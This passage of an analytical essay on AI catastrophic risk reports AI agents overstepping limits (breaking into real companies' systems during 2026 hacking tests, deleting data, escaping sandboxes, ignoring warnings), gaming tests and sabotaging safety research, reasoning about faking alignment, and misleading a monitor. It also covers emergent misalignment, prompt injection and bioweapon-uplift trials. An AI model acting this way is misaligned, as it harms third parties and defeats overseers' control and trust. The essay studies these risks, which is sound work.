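The comparison overstates the destructive agent's advantage, though, because it assumes that the agent can keep trying after each failure and that nobody learns from the earlier attempts. A single success is also much more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why attempts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail, even though people live in so many different places and circumstances. The Sociable reports RAND's view that an AI which started a pandemic would still have to reach isolated groups and kill the survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off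 Humans?*, a RAND scientist concludes that wiping out humanity wouldn't be easy.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once humans had lost control, an AI would have billions of years to carry out any plan. That is a reasonable answer if the AI has already taken over. But it assumes the AI would need lasting control, which an agent that wanted only destruction was supposed not to need.

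### "Recipes for ruin"

If most capable misaligned systems seek power, the high price of weapons offers limited protection, because those systems will try to acquire whatever they need. Without this general drive for power, the argument that catastrophe could happen depends almost entirely on cheap means of destruction and large numbers of agents. Suppose a million instances are running and one of them has a destructive aim. That instance may be able to start at once if a suitable weapon costs $1,000, but if the weapon costs $10 billion, it must first become extremely rich without anyone stopping it. AI Impacts similarly treats the broader argument for AI risk as a quantitative question that depends partly on how much badly motivated AI there is and how cheaply it can cause destruction.

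Amodei's moderate version assumes less about AI motives than an argument based on a general drive for power, but it depends more on technology that makes mass destruction cheap. He lists intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control as the ingredients for disaster. He doesn't list cheap means of destruction, presumably because he expects powerful AI to provide them.

One exception is an AI strong enough to dominate humanity, which would be dangerous even if weapons were expensive and it had no particular drive for power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare it to superintelligent aliens heading to Earth who could enslave or annihilate everyone. Even if every theory about the aliens' motives were wrong, their arrival would be frightening, because humans need very specific conditions to flourish and most possible goals would not preserve those conditions. Thorstad would presumably object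 that developers don't choose a system's goals at random from all possible goals. The argument is still a good reason for caution about overwhelmingly powerful systems, though not about the many weaker ones.

Nielsen focuses on technology. He defines a recipe for ruin as a cheap way to kill everyone, or perhaps more than 90 per cent of people, whereas Bostrom's hypothesis also allows for expensive technologies. Nielsen knows of no such recipe today, but thinks superhuman AI could quickly find ones that might otherwise have taken centuries. He thinks it matters little whether a cultist, an army or a rogue AI then uses one. He also counts a rogue AI as a recipe for ruin in itself. In a postscript, he admits that the first superhuman AI will probably be too expensive to qualify, but he expects cheap ones to follow.

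Nielsen uses fire to counter the common intuition that immense destruction can't be cheap. One person can start a fire for nothing and do billions of dollars' worth of damage. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. Damage therefore needn't be proportional to effort, but fire has limits, and people have had thousands of years to build defences against it. The example doesn't show that there is anything a thousand times worse left to discover. Nielsen acknowledges this, and describes a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, in which he thought the vulnerable world hypothesis likely, the acquaintance thought it extremely unlikely, and neither could prove the other wrong.

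### Whether aligning each system would be enough

Nielsen infers from this that aligning individual AI systems will not remove the danger. He compares it to making matches "safe". People protect themselves from fire with safer materials, smoke detectors, building regulations and fire brigades, so that a lit match does less harm, rather than by putting guardrails on matches. He calls the equivalent for AI "external alignment", meaning changes to the world outside the system.

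Nielsen's reason is that somebody else can always build a system without the restraints. Armed forces, some open-source developers and people who value truth above everything will not all accept the same limits. He also sees alignment as a less clear target than understanding reality, because it depends on what society considers acceptable, and people disagree about that and keep changing it. He therefore thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones.

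Nielsen goes further and suspects that much alignment work has made things worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, made ChatGPT more polite than earlier chatbots. That helped make it a huge commercial success, which helped set off the race to build more powerful AI. Nielsen doesn't want rogue systems, and he accepts that some alignment work is useful, but he regards alignment as only one part of safety.

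The claim that alignment won't remove the danger is hard to dispute, but how much alignment reduces the danger depends on how many catastrophic acts there would otherwise be. Suppose that aligning 99 per cent of agents cuts the expected number of such acts by the same proportion. If there would otherwise have been 0.1 acts a year, the annual risk of catastrophe falls from 9.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If there would have been a thousand a year, ten remain, and a catastrophe is still practically certain. Nielsen's pessimism about alignment therefore makes most sense if recipes for ruin are very cheap and many people want to use them.

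Some of his critics reply that developers could align AI systems to a better principle, such as never developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have often foreseen such dangers. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission, and biologists have already warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. A superhuman AI ought to foresee these dangers better than people do. If it also refused to make exceptions, the principle would stop both the reckless agent and the obedient one from developing such technologies, except where the AI failed to foresee the danger.

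This is a good answer for systems that adopt the principle, but Nielsen's objection is about systems that don't. Amodei and Bengio share that concern. Amodei says the worst AI companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, and Bengio doesn't see how to stop people building rogue systems even after others know how to build safe ones. The principle might still be enough if the systems that followed it were far ahead of the rest and helped defend everyone else.

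The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes pointed out to Nielsen that alignment would be the goal after all in the extreme case where one AI system became so dominant that nobody could build a rival. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and that the market will always pay people to work on it. He added that alignment research has probably made a single dominant system less likely, even while speeding progress towards one.

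## What AI agents have done in tests and real incidents

How much alignment reduces the danger depends partly on how imperfectly aligned AI systems behave. Nobody has reported an AI system trying to kill large numbers of people. But researchers have accidentally made ordinary models hostile, and since 2026 some AI agents have broken into real companies' computers to finish an exercise.

### Hostility from narrow training

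The closest thing to malice in language models is an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after further training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI, but when the researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent.

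The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learnt from the apparent bad intent, and not just from the code. This fits Amodei's view that training selects among humanlike characters, since a character who secretly sabotages people's programs would have other nasty opinions too. OpenAI researchers found some support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with morally dubious characters and largely controlled the effect. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's good behaviour.

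Other researchers have produced the effect in smaller models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, among other things, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Even a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, showed some effect. A longer version of Betley and colleagues' work, published in *Nature* in 2026, gives rates as high as 50 per cent.

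These models were only answering questions. A model that said humans should be slaves did not act on it, and may answer the same question pleasantly the next time. The result matters to the argument about cheap means of mass destruction because it took so little to make the models hostile. Anyone who can train an open-weight model could do the same, perhaps by accident, and every copy of the resulting model would share the fault.

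### When a model learns to cheat

Developers don't usually train models on sabotaged code, but they sometimes reward cheating by mistake. In this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked instead of doing the task. For example, a programming agent might tamper with the tests that check its work.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were open to cheating. Once the model had learnt to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to help with a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning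 about pretending to be aligned.

Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting didn't stop the cheating, but it reduced the other misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, presumably because cheating no longer implied that the model was a bad character.

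In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic then built a simplified simulation of the attack, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found that none of eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs.

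### Four break-ins

Anthropic wrote that assessment because its own models had attacked real targets. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into an organisation's systems. A later search found a fourth. In each case the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, which involves finding a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because someone had set up the environment wrongly. They ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, and worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

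The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that is available only to selected organisations. It published malicious software in the public repository that supplies code to most Python programs. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms checking new software. The model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter that firm's database. Along the way, it looked for money to buy a phone number it needed to open an account.

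Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data, and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule, searched for it, and broke into a stranger's system instead. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to its target and tried to give up, but the command to give up didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into an unrelated machine and read someone's personal information.

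None of this looks like malice or a general drive for power. Mythos 5 needed money only for the phone number, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that the internet they had reached was a simulation. The company changed its view after testing whether that belief was reasonable. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. Researchers also paused the run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It said yes up to 88 per cent of the time shortly after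 it had settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the software.

Correcting Mythos 5's belief that the target wasn't real didn't help much either. In one replay, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11 per cent to about 88 per cent. But the model went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, with or without those signs. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

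Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly treated the company as real but wrongly treated access as permitted, so evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

Some of this recklessness occurred because the agents had impossible tasks and no way to stop. When researchers told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A malicious agent seems unlikely to stop so readily.

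### Warnings that Mythos 5 ignored

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that July, in runs where it had deliberately turned on internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) confirms that the attempt failed and nobody was harmed.

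AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task can't keep its whole history in view, so it periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it what it thought of the attack.

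With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would hurt real people. This mismatch between what the models said and did depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models, all Anthropic's.

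This weakens the reassurance Thorstad drew from GPT-4o's sensible answer about Russell's cancer experiment. A model can condemn an action when asked about it and still take that action in the middle of a long job. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks, though they lacked the training details needed to check this.

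A plain statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan in Anthropic's replay, but sixteen hints and statements had no effect in AISI's. The position of the warning may explain some of the difference. Anthropic found that a reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. AISI put its additions in a summary of past work, where the model may have given them less weight than its own plan.

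Both sets of replays also start when the model has already chosen or is about to choose a harmful plan, so they give little evidence of how often models reach that point. Models differ a lot even from there. In Anthropic's replay of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

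A more general objection is that a model in a simulated test is right to think that nobody will get hurt. In Anthropic's reconstructions, Claude models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that this makes the results harder to interpret, but they would still count them as evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 wrongly came to the same conclusion about real people. That seems right for harms of the size the agents were causing, but it doesn't follow that an agent would release a plague because it thought the situation was fake.

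The excuses can also mislead whoever is monitoring the agent. When Anthropic had an AI monitor review transcripts of the Mythos 5 incident afterwards, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the summer's incidents had different causes but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents.

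### Obeying the wrong person

Agents can also cause harm by following a hostile person's instructions. In a "prompt injection" attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and an agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tested models against these attacks for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the most resistant model, one of Google's, followed the hidden instructions within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time. The least resistant, an open-weight model from Nvidia, did so 94.3 per cent of the time.

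Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This is more relevant to mass killing than cheating on programming tests is. A cultist could keep asking for months, so a model that eventually complies would do little to stop them, though whether its help would be useful is a separate question.

Models don't always obey, though. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research.

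### How much models differ

Cheating is so common that it is by far the easiest kind of misconduct to measure. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of hacking ability. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that reason openly about fooling whoever grades their work, and that sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat while ignoring it.

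In Gray Swan's tracker, the rate of cheating varied widely between models. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 per cent of the time. All of these were commercially important models in the same year, so building capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

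Even the low cheating rates matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met a hundred a day and had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating each time, independently of the others, it would cheat at least once on 55 per cent of days.

A model that rarely cheats may still misbehave in other ways. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model at the top of Gray Swan's list, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI may have improved the model since, or the two tests may measure different things.

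### Newer models and better training

Anthropic built two sets of simulated tasks to measure how often models behave as they did in its incidents. The first was a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, a model doing ordinary programming work could finish only by trying to escape its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

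| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The table supports Anthropic's statement that its newer models are better than Mythos 5, but it is less clear that they are better than the older ones. Attempts to leave the sandbox became rarer, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact figures, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In AISI's replay, the newer Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test, which would make the improvement less impressive.

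Anthropic could probably have made Mythos 5's reasoning less biased. It had prepared some impossible training tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now thinks this was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers went back to a point midway through the training and added more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the model's average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

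So alignment training can reduce recklessness, at least of a kind that developers know about. It is harder to say how far the benefit spreads, but Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report an encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested them on fictional dilemmas that the models faced themselves. The models' misbehaviour in that test fell to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

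Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in December 2026. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training taught the model little beyond the test. This makes good results on known kinds of misconduct weak evidence about a kind nobody has tested. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, because none included a task that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

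### Why a cheating rate is not the chance of a catastrophe

It would be a serious mistake to use a figure like Gray Swan's 0.8 per cent as p in the earlier formula, where p is the chance that an agent uses a means of mass destruction in a given year. With a million agents, the formula would then predict 8,000 such acts a year.

The rate of misbehaviour depends partly on which runs are counted, as the Claude incidents show. Testers choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave, whereas p covers everything an agent does in a year, most of which is routine. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of the runs designed to provoke it, and took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs at AISI. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs by various models, or about one in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found seven such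 runs in total, or about one in 69 million.

The other difficulty is that a model's cheating rate when the harm is trivial doesn't show how often it would choose to do catastrophic harm. Suppose a model cheats 4 per cent of the time when the harm is trivial, and there are five steps in severity from there to killing millions of people. If each step makes the model a tenth as likely to go ahead, it will choose the worst option in 4 out of every 10 million opportunities. If the steps make no difference, it will choose that option 4 per cent of the time, which is 100,000 times as often.

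A usable estimate would have to split the motive factor in the earlier formula into the number of dangerous opportunities an agent meets in a year and the chance that it takes one. Developers could estimate this number from records of real use, by counting how often agents get stuck on a task and could get past the obstacle by doing something harmful. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its tests arise in practice. The chances of success and interception depend on the weapon and the defences, so tests of the model's character can't measure them.

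To estimate how likely an agent is to take an opportunity to do harm, the most useful experiment would probably keep the task the same, raise the stakes, and measure how quickly the rate of harmful actions falls. AISI's replay is a small step in that direction, and its result is worrying because evidence that a real person would suffer hardly changed what Mythos 5 did. Researchers could combine such tests with the method Jones and colleagues used to forecast rare failures from a small sample.

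A test that ends without disaster proves very little. If a model behaves well in all of 150 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If a million agents each had one dangerous opportunity a year, that rate would allow up to 20,000 catastrophic choices a year. Many more runs would narrow the range, but only if the model treated them as real. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay results because the model too often recognised that it was in a simulation. UK AISI has made some progress with tests that imitate a coding assistant's everyday work, which models are less likely to recognise as tests. Convincing a model that it had found a cheap way to kill millions of people would be much harder, so any estimate for that case will have to be extrapolated from smaller harms.

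## How cheap and how deadly the means are

An agent with terrible motives can kill millions of people only if it has the means. The argument's first premise depends on at least one such means being cheap. The usual candidates are engineered diseases, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria.

Engineered diseases get the most attention because a contagious disease, unlike a bomb, spreads without further effort from the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, the twentieth round of infection produces about a million new cases. At five days a round, that takes a hundred days. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another.

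Money is a fairly weak obstacle. In *AI让生物武器更易研发*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Australian specialists say an individual would need equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars to develop a biological weapon. One of them, security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro, says laboratories have been able to make dangerous viruses for decades, and the real limit has been a shortage of expertise. He adds that having a recipe doesn't mean being able to carry it out. Most research on AI and biological weapons therefore focuses on whether AI can supply the missing skill.

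### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest trial. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people the use of a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of this kind of work. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Their only training was in safety and the use of AI.

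In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three of the project's core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

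The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Still, a 1.4-fold increase in each person's chance of success is far smaller than the thousandfold rise in the number of dangerous people that could follow if, as Amodei fears, AI gave everyone the skill.

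A less noticed and perhaps more worrying result is that five people with hardly any experience and no help from AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks. Some of this skill may therefore not be very rare among students with time and a laboratory. But the work was much easier than it would be for an attacker, because Active Site supplied the materials, the tasks were separate, and nobody had to hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

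*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies, including two smaller laboratory trials. Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. In the other, five people with AI tended to do better than five without, but ten people are too few to show much.

### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

The laboratory results surprised many people because AI models do so well on biology tests. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AI also helps novices a great deal with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were about four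 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the novices with AI did worse than the models did on their own, so they weren't using the models' full ability.

Experts write the test questions, and a well-written question already contains the facts that matter. A novice in a laboratory may not know which facts those are, or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work also depends on seeing and doing. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Inexperience with AI may also have contributed, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But on the task where Hong and colleagues could check whether using the models more helped, people who did so performed no better.

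The models were also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which required choosing the right components before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had ended up using a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41 per cent of those with a workable plan, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56. Lack of manual skill therefore explained less of the failure than the original count suggested.

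Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. That seems likely, though some of the people who received bad advice would presumably have failed anyway. Even at the 41 per cent success rate, about 25 of the 60 people who started this task would have completed it, twice as many as did.

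How much this matters depends on which skills an attacker needs. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even state programmes with huge budgets struggled, because the necessary know-how belonged to experienced teams and was hard to pass on. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that people lump together skills that differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to carry out a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months by their estimate, and learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They point out that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international genetic engineering competition every year.

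Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. The Active Site trial supports their view of how quickly people can learn, since more than half of the internet group kept human cells alive and growing, which researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. It gives less support to the claim that basic skills are enough, because over 90 per cent of participants failed to finish the core tasks. Aum Shinrikyo also failed in its attempts to make biological weapons, despite having a trained virologist and years to work.

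### People who already have training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also have less to learn, so they may be a greater worry than beginners even though there are fewer of them.

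The main evidence comes from AI developers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. People using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The best plan contained two, so every plan would have failed. In five runs as an agent, the model did about as well as the people, averaging four mistakes.

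In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to devise a plan for a biological catastrophe. The graders did not think any plan both drew heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. The model often elaborated on a bad idea with no warning that it was bad. Real experts, by contrast, could consistently produce largely feasible plans. That small group was therefore already dangerous before AI, and the model mostly saved them time.

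By September, Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58 per cent on a virology test on which experts average 22 per cent. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but restricts it as though it could. The company judges that the model cannot yet replace a world-leading specialist. Testers found that some of the quantities it gave were guesses and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Its answers also understated practical obstacles until someone challenged them. Users who knew how to question the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their later work.

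Another exercise in the same round of tests suggests that this gap can close. Teams pairing a biologist with an AI specialist wrote plans to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from those of general biologists, and seven of the nine participants surveyed said the job would have been impossible without the AI model. This exercise also tested only written plans, so it doesn't show what the teams could do in a laboratory. None of these trials measured how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work, which is probably the most important missing evidence.

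AI might also make an engineered disease deadlier. According to a New York Times analysis summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr, the greater danger lies in specialised models trained directly on genetic data, which can design viruses that have never existed in nature. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy thinks chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on the overall risk so far, but that this could change as the specialised models develop. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent acting alone has ever started a biological weapons project or obtained the materials for one.

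### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters with good records. They estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to about 0.4 per cent if the models also had safeguards and screening of DNA orders was compulsory.

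Many of the experts thought this test result was years away, but AI had already achieved it. Taken at face value, the forecasts implied the risk was already well above 0.3 per cent. That inference depends on whether a good test score leads to success in the laboratory, which the Active Site trial later examined.

The institute asked 77 people, some with strong forecasting records and others with expertise in biosecurity or virology, to predict that trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 27 per cent success with AI and 12 per cent without. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This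 estimate also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and both surveys included accidents.

The forecasters also said how a future trial would change their estimates. If 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 5 per cent without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7 per cent. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double their estimate of the risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles and AI would not affect every route to an outbreak. They expected only 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, which now looks low if newer models have stopped making the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

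*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a lone attacker. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a complex virus by 10 percentage points, and could also help them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added risk gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which would put many of these epidemics at or near the threshold for a catastrophe.

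The 10-point rise is the questionable part. The Active Site figures are consistent with anything from about 10 points worse to 7 points better with AI, so the 2025 models probably produced a smaller rise than that, even in a supplied laboratory with a harmless virus, though newer models might reach it.

All these forecasts are judgements about an event with almost no precedent. In the institute's second survey, before the results came out, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The changes between scenarios are probably more informative than the levels.

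### Cyberattack

The need for skill is disappearing much faster in cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to widely available hacking software, designed for testing defences, which attackers combine with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other models. AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC did not see attackers exploit any new weaknesses.

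Only three weeks earlier, officials had said that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now find and use weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long.

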